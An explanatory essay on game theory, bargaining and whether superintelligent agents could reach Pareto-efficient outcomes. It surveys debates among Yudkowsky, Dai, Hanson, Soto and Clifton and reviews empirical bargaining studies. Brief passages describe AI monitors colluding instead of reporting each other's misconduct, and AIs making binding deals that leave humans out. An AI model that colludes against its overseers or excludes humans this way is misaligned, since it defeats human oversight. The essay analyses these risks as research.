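# Could superintelligent agents coordinate to reach the Pareto frontier, and why do humans fall short of it?

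## What the Pareto frontier is and how a group can fall short of it

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes available to a group in which no member can do better unless another does worse. The concept is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) and is a basic tool of welfare economics and of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Human groups often fall short of the frontier. They go to war, fail to reach deals that both sides could have accepted, and overfish shared waters.

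War is the clearest case. Fighting usually destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some division of the undamaged whole would usually have left each side with more than it has afterwards. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) argues that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a risky and costly fight. Powell (2006) calls the question of why states fail to reach such settlements the inefficiency puzzle of war.

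Some writers expect superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to miss far fewer Pareto improvements than humans do. Whether they are right depends partly on what counts as missing one, which can mean several different things.

### Payoffs, disagreement and equilibrium

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one party, as that party judges it. It covers everything the party cares about, which may include other people. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If u_i(a) is party i's payoff in outcome a, then moving from b to a is a Pareto improvement when u_i(a) ≥ u_i(b) for every party and u_i(a) > u_i(b) for at least one. An outcome is efficient when no Pareto improvement on it is feasible, and the Pareto frontier is the set of all efficient outcomes.

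The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to either of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. War is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each on average, so the disagreement point is (40, 40). In a peaceful split, they divide the full 100. Both do better than they would by fighting if each gets more than 40, so they could agree on any split that gives each side between 40 and 60.

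A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. This makes the equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for the parties.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma: an equilibrium below the frontier

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).

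The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives this version of the prisoner's dilemma. The police have arrested two people for an armed robbery but can prove only that they stole the getaway car. Each may confess or stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets ten years. If both confess, they get five years each, and if neither does, they get two years each. The payoffs are 4 for going free, 3 for two years, 2 for five years and 0 for ten years. Prisoner I's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

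| | II confesses | II stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **I confesses** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **I stays silent** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

If player II confesses, player I gets 2 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. If player II stays silent, player I gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. Confessing is better for player I in both cases, and the same reasoning holds for player II. Both confessing is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player 2. Each would get 3 if both stayed silent, but neither player can make this Pareto improvement alone.

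Mutual confession is also the only cell below the frontier. In each of the two cells where only one prisoner confesses, that prisoner already gets the best possible payoff, and any change that helped the other would reduce it.

Being able to talk would not help the prisoners unless they could also enforce their promises. If prisoner I trusted prisoner II to keep a promise of silence, prisoner I could go free by confessing, and prisoner II is in the same position. Letting prisoner II choose second, after seeing what prisoner I does, would not change the outcome either. Prisoner II would confess after a confession (for a payoff of 2 rather than 0) and also after silence (4 rather than 3). Prisoner I knows this and so confesses at the start.

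Two altruists who each want only to feed the hungry children of a different city can face payoffs of exactly this form, so selfishness isn't the cause. Both prisoners also reason correctly, and thinking harder about the same table leads them to the same outcome. To do better, they need a different game, for instance one in which somebody punishes broken promises.

Ordinary trade has the same structure. Suppose Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each values their own cap at $10 and the other's at $15. If they swap, each ends up with a cap worth $15 to them instead of $10. But whether or not Rose hands over her cap, Bill is $10 better off keeping his, and the same is true for Rose. Anyone who designs a market has to overcome or avoid this problem.

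A group can also settle below the frontier when no one is tempted to cheat. Suppose two players each pick one of two options. If both pick the first, they get 10 each. If both pick the second, they get 1 each, and if they pick differently, they get nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, so players who have settled on the second option can stay stuck there. Unlike players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can reach the frontier just by talking and agreeing to switch together.

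### Chicken: several efficient outcomes and no agreement on which

Two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Each would like the other to swerve, and both dread a crash.

| | II swerves | II drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **I swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **I drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Of the four cells, only the crash is inefficient. The two pure equilibria are the cells in which exactly one driver swerves. If the other driver drives on, a driver gets 2 by swerving and 0 by driving on, but if the other swerves, the driver gets 6 by swerving and 7 by driving on. So each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's, and each wants the other to be the one who swerves.

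If nothing determines which driver should yield, then in the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, each drives on at random one time in three. They crash one time in nine, and each gets 4.67 on average. If both swerved, each would get 6.

In a milder game related to Chicken, often called Bach or Stravinsky, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, uses it to describe agents who must all pick the same efficient outcome out of many and who do badly if they pick different ones. One reasonable rule might favour the concert with the larger total payoff, and another the concert with the more equal payoffs. Economists have proposed a number of such rules, known as bargaining solutions, which do not always select the same outcome. If the friends follow different rules, they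 may end up alone at different concerts even though both know the whole frontier.

### Fairness and outsiders

Efficiency is a weak requirement. Suppose two people divide 100 units. A 50–50 split is efficient, but so is 100–0, since any change would take something from the person who has it all. A 45–45 split with 10 thrown away is inefficient, though most people would call it fairer than 100–0. Moving from 45–45 to 100–0 would put the pair on the frontier, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, because one person would lose 45.

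The disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree, usually rules out a 100–0 split in practice. Neither of the two states above would accept 0, because each can expect 40 from a war. But if two people would both get nothing without a deal, the one who gets 0 is no worse off for accepting it. So a party with a poor alternative can do very badly out of an efficient deal.

Whether an outcome is efficient also depends on which parties are counted. Mutual silence is a Pareto improvement on mutual confession for the two prisoners, but it may not be for the people they robbed. Or suppose two factories agree to dump waste in a river, which saves each of them 10 and costs a town downstream 50. The agreement is efficient if only the factories are counted. If the town is counted too and has money to bargain with, the agreement is inefficient, because the town could pay each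 factory 12 to stop. Each factory would then have 12 instead of 10, and the town would lose 24 instead of 50. But if the town has nothing to offer, stopping would cost each factory 10, so the dumping is efficient even though the town is counted and loses 50.

The same issue comes up when AI systems cooperate. Some safety methods have AI agents check on one another, which works only if the agents report the misconduct they see. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models the case in which each agent is tempted to report the other as a Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is collusion. Both agents prefer colluding to both being reported, but collusion defeats the purpose of the check. So if superintelligent agents did reach the frontier, it would matter a great deal whether it was defined by human payoffs as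 well as their own.

### Judging before and after the event

Whether a group did as well as it could can depend on whether we judge it with hindsight or by what people knew beforehand. With hindsight, we ask whether there was an outcome that everyone would have preferred, while the other test is whether there was a choice that everyone would have preferred given what they knew at the time.

*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007) describes a production project that costs 100 and, under a diligent manager, returns 240 half the time and nothing the other half. If two partners each put 50 into such a project, share any return equally, and care only about their average winnings, investing is worth 60 to each of them. That is more than the 50 they would otherwise keep, so investing is efficient beforehand if their only alternative is to keep the money. Half the time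 the project fails, and both partners then wish they had stayed out. Judging them only by hindsight would count half of all such ventures as coordination failures, even though the partners chose well and were unlucky.

An outcome can also be on the Pareto frontier when judged by actual payoffs but below it when judged by expected payoffs beforehand. Suppose a lone confessor in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 10 instead of 4, and treat the payoffs as amounts rather than just rankings. Mutual silence still gives 3 each, and no other outcome gives both prisoners more. But if the two could bind themselves to a coin toss over which of them confesses, each would expect 5. Even without a shared coin, if each independently confessed half the time, both would average 3.75. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma, mutual cooperation in a symmetric game stays on the frontier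 only if it pays each player at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get.

War fails both tests. Beforehand, each of the two states expects 40 from fighting and could have had 50. Afterwards, the winner has 90, which is the value of the territory minus the cost of the war, and the loser has −10. Both would have done better if the loser had handed over 95 per cent of the territory without fighting.

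Private information, meaning facts relevant to the bargain that only one party knows, calls for a further standard. In another of Myerson's examples, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. All four combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own figure. Trade would create a gain of $100 in one combination, $20 in two others, and none in the last, so the average possible gain is $35. No bargaining procedure captures all of it, because traders can profit by misstating their figures. The best attainable average is $33.33, so even flawless bargainers would fall $1.67 short on average as long as their figures stayed private.

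Economists call a procedure incentive efficient if, given people's temptation to lie, no other procedure would be better for everyone. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six concepts of efficiency, depending on when one assesses people's welfare and whether one takes incentives into account. The stages are before anyone knows their own value (ex ante), when each person knows only their own (interim), and when everyone knows all the values (ex post). The procedure that yields an average total gain of $33.33 gives no profit to a seller whose value is $80. That seller would prefer another procedure, in which bargains between an eager and a reluctant trader succeed only half the time but on better terms for the reluctant one. It brings the $80 seller an average of $5 but lowers the average total gain to $30. It too is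 incentive efficient at the interim stage, because no alternative would be better for every possible kind of buyer and seller.

### How far below the frontier

When payoffs are in money, a single number can express the distance. The shortfall is the share of the available joint gain that the parties fail to realise, counting gains from the disagreement point:

shortfall = 1 − (joint gain realised ÷ joint gain available)

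War leaves the two states with 80 between them and peace with 100, so the available gain is 20. If they agree to divide the territory equally but spend 5 each on guarding the new border, they end up with 90. They have gained 10, so the shortfall is 50 per cent of the available gain, though the waste is only 10 per cent of the territory's value. The shortfall also depends on the benchmark. In Myerson's sale, the best attainable procedure falls about 5 per cent short of the full $35, but has no shortfall against the most that can be achieved given private information.

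Money makes this work because people can transfer it to each other. Suppose Bill ends up with both caps, worth $25 to him, and Rose with none. If they can exchange only caps, that outcome is efficient, since any change would leave Bill worse off. If payments are allowed, they could instead swap caps and have Rose pay Bill $11. Bill would then have $26 and Rose $4, so both would be better off. When payments are free and unlimited, the efficient outcomes are exactly those with the largest total, so the shortfall is zero on the frontier and only there. However, the measure treats a dollar lost by a poor person the same as a dollar lost by a millionaire.

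Without money, adding up different people's payoffs stops making sense. Often the numbers show only an order of preference. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of an agent whose three options score 3, 2 and 1. Scores of 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 would describe the same agent equally well. Theorists can use an agent's choices among gambles to construct numbers that also measure how strong the preferences are, but these still have no unit in common with anyone else's. Multiplying prisoner II's payoffs by ten in the original dilemma changes neither II's preferences nor which three cells are efficient. But mutual silence no longer has the largest total. It now adds up to 33, while the cell in which prisoner I gets ten years and II goes free adds up to 40.

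We can still tell whether an outcome lies on the frontier, because that requires only each party's own ranking of the outcomes. If we also know how strongly each party prefers some outcomes to others, we can calculate the factor by which every party's gain over the disagreement point could grow at once. For the two states with their guarded border, that factor is two, because each state's gain could rise from 5 to 10. Rescaling either state's numbers doesn't change the factor.

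## The argument that superintelligent agents would come close to the frontier

The case for expecting superintelligent agents to do better than humans has four premises:

1. When a group is heading for an outcome below the Pareto frontier, there is another outcome that every member prefers.
2. Agents that capable would see it.
3. They would have, or could build, the means to agree on it and to hold each other to the agreement.
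4. Disputes over how to split the gain would not use it up.

If all four are true, the group ends up on the frontier or close to it.

Premise 1 is almost true by definition, provided that the parties can share the benefit of a Pareto improvement so that each is better off. For example, the two states disputing a territory would both prefer any split between 40–60 and 60–40 to war.

The other premises are about what the parties can do. The states have to know roughly how a war would go, or they may not agree on which splits are better than fighting. Each has to be able to trust the other not to attack after they draw the border. And they have to settle on one split, even though one state would prefer 59–41 and the other 41–59.

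### Yudkowsky's strong version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts a strong version of the argument. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto paraphrases it as the claim that superintelligences would surely be smart enough to reach Pareto-optimal outcomes without getting stuck in clashing commitments.

This confidence goes back to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In standard game theory, two rational players who know all about each other will both confess if they play only once. Yudkowsky doubted that two perfectly sane, hyperintelligent players would be stuck with this outcome, and developed timeless decision theory, a new theory of rational choice, to look for a way to avoid it.

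*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests ways that AIs could make agreements they trust. They might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves so that other AIs could see they were trustworthy, or two AIs could jointly oversee the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. These methods would take a lot of effort, but it could be worthwhile because a guarantee that nobody will break a deal makes many new deals possible. According to the supplement, humans would probably be left out of such arrangements. The supplement shows that superintelligences would have options that humans lack, but not that any of these methods would work.

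Yudkowsky's case is weakest on how agents would divide the gain. He thinks that rigid demands are dangerous only among agents who foolishly give in to anyone who seems committed, and that agents can deter unfair offers by refusing them often enough. But he has acknowledged that he doesn't know how to solve the underlying problem. Premise 4 therefore rests partly on the expectation that agents much smarter than us would find a solution that nobody has found yet.

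### Dai's argument and Hanson's doubts

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written extensively on decision theory, argued in 2019 that AIs will probably be able to coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. One way would be for several AIs to merge into one that pursues a compromise between their goals. Critics objected that advanced AIs may not have goals that anyone can cleanly separate out and combine.

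Dai also has a more general argument that doesn't depend on merging. Biological evolution explored only a small part of the space of possible minds. AI designers, or evolution among AIs, will be able to explore much more of it, and that larger region is bound to contain minds much better at coordination than humans. Since coordinating well is a competitive advantage, designers and selection will both favour such minds.

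Even if these minds are possible, others may outcompete them. Dai recognised that designers might have to give up some coordination ability to get something they valued more, but thought this would become less likely as they explored more designs. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the discussion, questioned whether cooperation is an advantage, since natural selection often favours an organism that benefits from others' cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that the cooperation he meant would come with some mechanism to keep it mutual. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument from competition depend on premise 3, because without a way to enforce deals, competition could just as well favour cheats.

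Dai does not share all of Yudkowsky's optimism either. Dai has thought about clashing commitments on and off since 2009 and is unsure that a good solution exists even in theory. Someone can believe that AIs will coordinate far more easily than humans and, without contradiction, doubt that they will always reach the frontier.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted even the weaker claim, calling it "implausible on its face" that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He had earlier written that agents whose values match perfectly can still coordinate badly. This puzzled Dai, who thought that most real coordination costs come from differences in values. In large companies, for example, employees shirk, managers expand their departments for their own benefit, and the company spends money monitoring them. Academics focus on publishing papers rather than on the most important problems because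 a rule that rewards publication is easier to enforce than one that rewards importance. Dai thought easier enforcement alone would probably remove much of the cost.

But agents with the same goal can still get in each other's way. Two rescue teams that both want only to find a lost hiker may search the same valley. They need to share what they know and divide up the work, which gets harder as the number of teams grows. Hanson's later writing also stresses size. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he argues that large organisations are in effect already superintelligences compared with individual humans, yet are hard to coordinate and control. In another, quoted in *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, he adds that a far more powerful AI system would have to manage "now-enormous internal coordination problems".

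*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that AIs will be much more intelligent than any organisation, but that isn't enough if the problems grow along with the intelligence. A better reply is that organisations consist of people with different aims who can't read each other's minds, whereas a thousand copies of one AI could start with the same goals and knowledge. How much this helps depends on how much of the human shortfall comes from conflicting aims rather than from problems like that of the rescue teams. It also helps less when the AIs come from different developers and have different goals.

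### Soto's objection: cheating improves too

We can usually expect a superintelligence to do things that look impossible to us, but Soto argues that this holds only for tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the agent gets smarter. Beating a human at Go and turning the solar system into computers are such tasks, because neither the human nor the solar system becomes harder to deal with when the AI improves. Beating a copy of itself at Go is different, because any improvement to the AI also improves its opponent.

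Soto thinks that reaching the Pareto frontier is more like playing against the copy. As agents become more intelligent, they can find more reliable ways to cooperate. But each can also find cleverer ways to trick the others and get a slightly larger share, and in some situations it has an incentive to do so. Soto allows that cooperation might improve much faster than cheating, and then agents above a certain level would coordinate easily. But that is an extra assumption, and the observation that superintelligences are very clever doesn't support it.

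Coordination does differ from Go in a way that favours the optimists. One player's win at Go is the other's loss, so neither is better off if both improve equally. But both parties to a deal lose if distrust prevents it, so each has a reason to make its own cheating harder, for instance by letting the other inspect it.

For cooperation to become easier, checking promises would have to become easier relative to faking them. Cryptography has a similar asymmetry, since adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key but barely changes the owner's work. If checking promises had the same advantage over faking them, growth in computing power on both sides would favour the honest party.

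Growth could also favour concealment. One commenter on Soto's essay describes an agent that decides by following one randomly chosen branch of a complicated procedure. The agent runs only that branch, while anyone trying to predict it would have to simulate many. Others can refuse to deal with such an agent only if they can tell that it is hiding something and can do without the deal.

Alternatively, there might be a limit to how good cheating can get. Soto points out that even playing Go against a copy would have a maximum difficulty if the game had a winning strategy that some physically possible program could carry out. Similarly, if there is a kind of agreement that no amount of cleverness can defeat, and the agents are smart enough to find it, more intelligence won't help a cheat.

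A deal can hold even when cheating is possible, as long as cheating is unprofitable. Suppose a party gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 40 if it is caught. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so cheating is profitable only if the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. If superintelligent agents were better than humans at cheating and better by the same amount at detecting it, the chance of detection would be the same as it is among humans. They would then need larger penalties for cheating, or smaller gains from it, to deter it better than humans do.

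None of this would stop an agent from openly claiming a larger share. An agent that visibly binds itself to accept no less than 70 per cent isn't deceiving anyone, and better ways of proving commitments only make its demand more effective. Soto's essay is mainly about this kind of problem. An agent that always adapts to what others do invites them to exploit it, but two agents that never adapt may end up in conflict. An agent has to decide, while it still knows little about the others, how far to let its actions depend on what it learns about them. No rule is right for every set of starting beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs can adopt incompatible policies. Learning more doesn't solve the problem either, because the other superintelligences are also becoming more sophisticated.

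Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never be worse off for learning something, unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for learning. Soto agreed that such an agent can safely learn anything, but said the difficulty was choosing which information to act on. Soto had also seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would arrive at beliefs, or ideas of fairness, compatible enough for them to reach the frontier.

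In the essay's conclusion, Soto puts the chances below 50 per cent for a group of optimistic claims, including the claim that superintelligences will easily coordinate on Pareto-optimal outcomes from the start. In the comments, Soto adds that agreements among agents who interact directly may be among the most likely items on the list. Soto therefore doubts that coordination will be easy, but doesn't predict that it will usually fail.

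### How rational agents could still end up in costly conflict

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni list the ways highly capable agents could still fail. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of what the human mind can. They count a conflict as costly if all the agents involved would have preferred the same alternative outcome, and they treat agents as rational if they maximise their expected payoff. Building on Fearon's explanations for war, they identify six causes of costly conflict and also consider conflict that isn't costly to at least one of the agents. The table shows which premise, if any, each of these puts in doubt.

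| Cause | Example | Premise in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A state attacks because it thinks its rival will probably give up quickly | 2 (seeing the better outcome) |
| Inability to make credible commitments | A state attacks a rival that will soon be stronger | 3 (agreeing and enforcing) |
| A prize that the parties can neither divide nor allot by lottery | Two states fight over a holy site | 3 |
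| Settling on a worse equilibrium when a better one exists | Two players stay with an option that pays 1 each when another pays 10 each | 3 |
| Miscoordination | Two drivers in a game of Chicken each expect the other to swerve | 4 (splitting the gain) |
| Fear of agents that punish cooperation | An agent turns down every deal because it thinks some others attack those who offer deals | 3 |
| Conflict that isn't costly to one of the agents | An agent wants above all to harm its rival | None, because the outcome is already on the frontier |

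Miscoordination can also happen between agents who want the same outcome. In *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two people who want to meet in New York but haven't agreed on a place. Talking would solve their problem, but the drivers in Chicken would still disagree about who should swerve even if they talked.

Clifton and colleagues argue informally that their list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases. A 2010 theorem by Kalai and colleagues covers parties who have no private information, can share a lottery, and can each commit to cooperate if the others do. For these parties, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, the parties must have private information or lack the lottery or the commitments. If there is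 an efficient equilibrium, they can still settle on a worse one, or misjudge each other's strategies and reach no equilibrium. Clifton and colleagues think it unlikely that capable agents would settle on a worse equilibrium, and implausible that fear of punishment would stop them from cooperating.

A lottery is of little use unless both sides can commit to accepting the result. Suppose state A has a 90 per cent chance of conquering state B, war would cost each side $1 trillion, and B's territory is worth $20 trillion to each of them. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die and giving A the territory on nine of the ten faces. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, with the same 90 per cent chance of winning. Overall, B would have a 99 per cent chance of losing its territory. Its expected loss would be 0.99 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = $19.9 trillion, compared with 0.9 × 20 + 1 =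 $19 trillion if it fought at once. B would therefore refuse to roll, although a binding roll would save each side $1 trillion.

Superintelligent agents might be much better than humans at making such a roll binding and at proving what they know. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, if agents can make both their cooperation and their disclosures conditional on the other side doing the same, an efficient equilibrium always exists. The agents still have to reach it, and in Chicken the efficient equilibria differ in who gives way. Even agents that are very good at proving their commitments will sometimes have to make them before they know what others have committed to.

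Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that even superintelligent agents might not avoid this danger, because the advantage of committing first could push them to commit before they are wise enough to choose well. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that they could avoid it, but within days its author added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument.

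Agents might also lack the means that premise 3 assumes. Clifton and colleagues suggest that early AGIs may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect their rivals or design more transparent successors. Even an AGI that could build such a successor might hold back, because a rival could get ahead while it did the work. These problems affect early systems, so they don't show that mature superintelligences would fail, but they matter if early systems start wars or make commitments that their successors can't undo.

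A third obstacle could last, because a very complex agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that the only way to discover it is to run simulations that take a lot of compute. Even then, it may be hard to verify that the agent has disclosed the truth.

It is also uncertain whether every improvement in agents' ability to make commitments or disclose information would help. If threats become more credible, agents may make more of them, and the losses from carrying them out could outweigh the gains from better deals. An argument about what perfectly trustworthy agents would achieve may therefore be a poor guide to agents that are only somewhat more trustworthy than humans.

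The last row of the table is different, because an agent that wants conflict isn't failing to coordinate. Clifton and colleagues think it quite unlikely that an agent would lose nothing from conflict, but milder versions of the same preferences make peace harder too. Suppose each of the two states counts half of what the other gets as a loss to itself. War is then worth 40 − 20 = 20 to each, and a state that receives x of the 100 values the split at x − ½(100 − x), which is more than 20 only if x is above about 46.7. The range of splits that both prefer to war shrinks from 40–60 to roughly 47–53, which leaves much less room for error about the other side's strength or demands. If each state counts everything the other gets as a loss, the range disappears and war is efficient by their own standards.

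Training could produce such preferences. If developers select the AI agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can come out ahead by giving up some of its own score to reduce another's by more. Dai's argument assumes that competition will favour agents that coordinate well, but that depends on whether agents are rewarded for how much they gain or for how far they beat the others.

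## Private information: why bargainers miss deals that would help both

Private information can ruin a deal because each side may profit by misstating it, as Myerson's example of a sale showed. Suppose a seller would accept $40 for a bicycle but holds out for $60, and a buyer who would have paid $55 goes home. They lose the $15 gain they could have shared. Holding out was still reasonable, because a seller who admits to needing only $40 will probably get little more. Fearon argued that states that bluff about their strength can end up at war in the same way.

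### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives a precise result on how far this problem can be avoided when one seller has a single object and there is one possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them and sees the other's value as a random draw from a known range. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither trader can be sure that a sale would help both. Both care only about their average gain.

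Three more conditions concern the bargaining itself. Taking part is voluntary, so nobody joins if they expect to lose. No outsider adds money. Each trader reports whatever serves them best, given what they expect the other to do. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

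The proof covers haggling, sealed offers, mediation and any other procedure because it uses the revelation principle. A machine can replace any bargaining game in equilibrium. It asks each trader for their value, works out what someone with that value would have done in the game, and carries out the result. If a trader could gain by lying to the machine, they could also have gained in the original game by acting like someone with a different value, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore only has to show that no machine to which traders willingly tell the truth arranges every worthwhile sale.

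None of these conditions limits the intelligence of the traders in the theorem. They already know the odds, calculate perfectly and never overlook an opportunity, so making them smarter would not change the result as long as their values stay private and each says whatever benefits them most.

The impossibility does depend on the other conditions. If the buyer's value were certain to be above $60 and the seller's below $50, they could always trade at $55. Gaps in the ranges can also make full efficiency possible. Suppose the seller's value is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's is either $0 or $3. If they fix the price at $2 and let either refuse, every worthwhile sale will happen. But Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that adding even a small chance of values throughout the two ranges makes full efficiency impossible again.

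More traders also help. Work reviewed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that losses disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But many important bargains involve only two parties, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) still treats the theorem as the basic explanation of why private information hinders them.

### How much the traders lose in the standard example

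In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost in half of all pairs. If all of those pairs traded, the average gain across all pairs, including those with no reason to trade, would be $16.67.

To see why they can't achieve this, suppose that some procedure did arrange every worthwhile sale. A buyer who values the object at $60 would get it 60 per cent of the time. A buyer who values it at $61 could pretend to value it at $60 and gain $1 more than the $60 buyer from each sale, or 60 cents more on average. So the procedure has to leave the $61 buyer at least 60 cents better off than the $60 buyer, or the $61 buyer will pretend. When these steps are added up over the whole range of values, buyers must gain at least $16.67 on average, and so must sellers. Together they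 would need $33.33, twice what their trades create, so an outsider would have to put in the other $16.67.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. The average gain is then $14.06, about 84 per cent of what it would be if every beneficial sale took place. The procedure achieves this with only 9/16 of those sales because the ones it misses are those with the smallest gains.

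A simple game can reach this limit. Both traders write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller asks for $25 plus two-thirds of the seller's cost, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two-thirds of the item's value to the buyer. A seller with a cost of $30 asks for $45. A buyer who values the item at $60 offers $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. But a buyer who values it at $50 offers only $41.67, so they miss a deal that would have gained them $20 in total.

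The buyer and seller would both do better on average if both wrote down their true values, but neither could count on the other to do so. Against an honest seller, a buyer who valued the item at $60 would gain an average of $9 by offering $60 and $12 by offering $40.

A broker could make matters worse. If the traders could deal only through a profit-maximising broker, the broker would allow a sale only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's cost by at least $50. A quarter of the worthwhile deals would go through, producing half of the total possible gain, and the broker would keep half of that.

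### How people do in real markets

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) was the first study to compare actual negotiations with these limits. It used data on about 265,000 bargaining sequences from American wholesale auctions, where car dealers buy cars from other dealers, rental companies, banks and manufacturers. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret minimum price, that bidder and the seller exchange offers. Larsen estimated buyers' values from the bidding, and upper and lower bounds on sellers' values from their responses to the auction price.

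| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by fleet and leasing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Available gain lost per negotiation | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Shortfall | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Failed negotiations in which both sides could have gained | 49–64% | 58–69% |

Private information alone explains very little of this loss. For dealers' cars, Larsen calculated that the best procedure allowed by the theorem would lose only $9–59 per negotiation, less than 3 per cent of the available gain. Most sellers valued their cars well below what buyers would pay, so sellers' and buyers' valuations overlapped much less than in the standard example.

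The bargainers fell well short of even this limit. Larsen suggests that they may have settled into an inefficient equilibrium, or that exchanging offers may be a poor procedure. The theoretically best procedures may be too complicated for people to use, since they require everyone to know how values are distributed and to understand why honesty is in their interest. Superintelligent agents should find all of these problems easier to overcome, so in a market like this they could recover most of the loss without revealing any secrets. Larsen cautions, however, that these problems also stem from private information and might disappear without it.

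There is some evidence that skilled mediators help bargainers reach deals. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, studied tens of thousands of used-car negotiations in which a company's employees relayed offers by phone. The best mediators were 22 per cent more likely than the worst to close a deal. They helped the two sides agree sooner rather than pushing those who disagreed to keep negotiating.

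Bargaining on eBay also fails often. A buyer can offer less than the listed price, and the seller can accept, refuse or counter. Each side gets up to three rounds, according to NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*. Theory predicts immediate agreement when nobody has private information. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, which studied more than 25 million listings, found that one-third of negotiations ended that way, but most ended in delay or no deal. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* estimated that for the median product, 43 per cent of negotiations break down even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

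Bargaining breaks down less often when people can communicate. On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began to let desktop users, but not mobile users, send a message with an offer. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023), in *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, compared the two groups and found that the rate of breakdown fell by 14 per cent among people who sent messages because of the change. People used the feature at once, but breakdowns fell only later, which fits the idea that regular users had to learn what to write.

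### Why talking beats the theoretical limit

In laboratory experiments, people who talk before bargaining can do better than the theorem's limit. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, let people communicate before writing down their prices in the sealed-offer game. They gained more than any equilibrium allows, especially when talking face to face. Pairs did this by settling on a single price that reflected both of their values. McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, in *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining*, compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication in a similar game, and also found that communication helps people do better than economic theory predicts.

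This doesn't contradict the theorem, because many of these people didn't say whatever would earn them the most. Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining* shows that a small proportion of players who always reveal their true values and say they are keen to trade can account for the extra efficiency. Strategic players then use the conversation to signal that they will drive a harder bargain.

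People aren't always honest enough to avoid missing deals, though. Possajennikov and Saran (2018), in *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, gave sellers a cost of 10 or 70 and buyers a value of 30 or 90, a special case in which even purely strategic players could complete every worthwhile trade. Talking face to face improved the results, but the players still missed some deals because some of them lied about their values.

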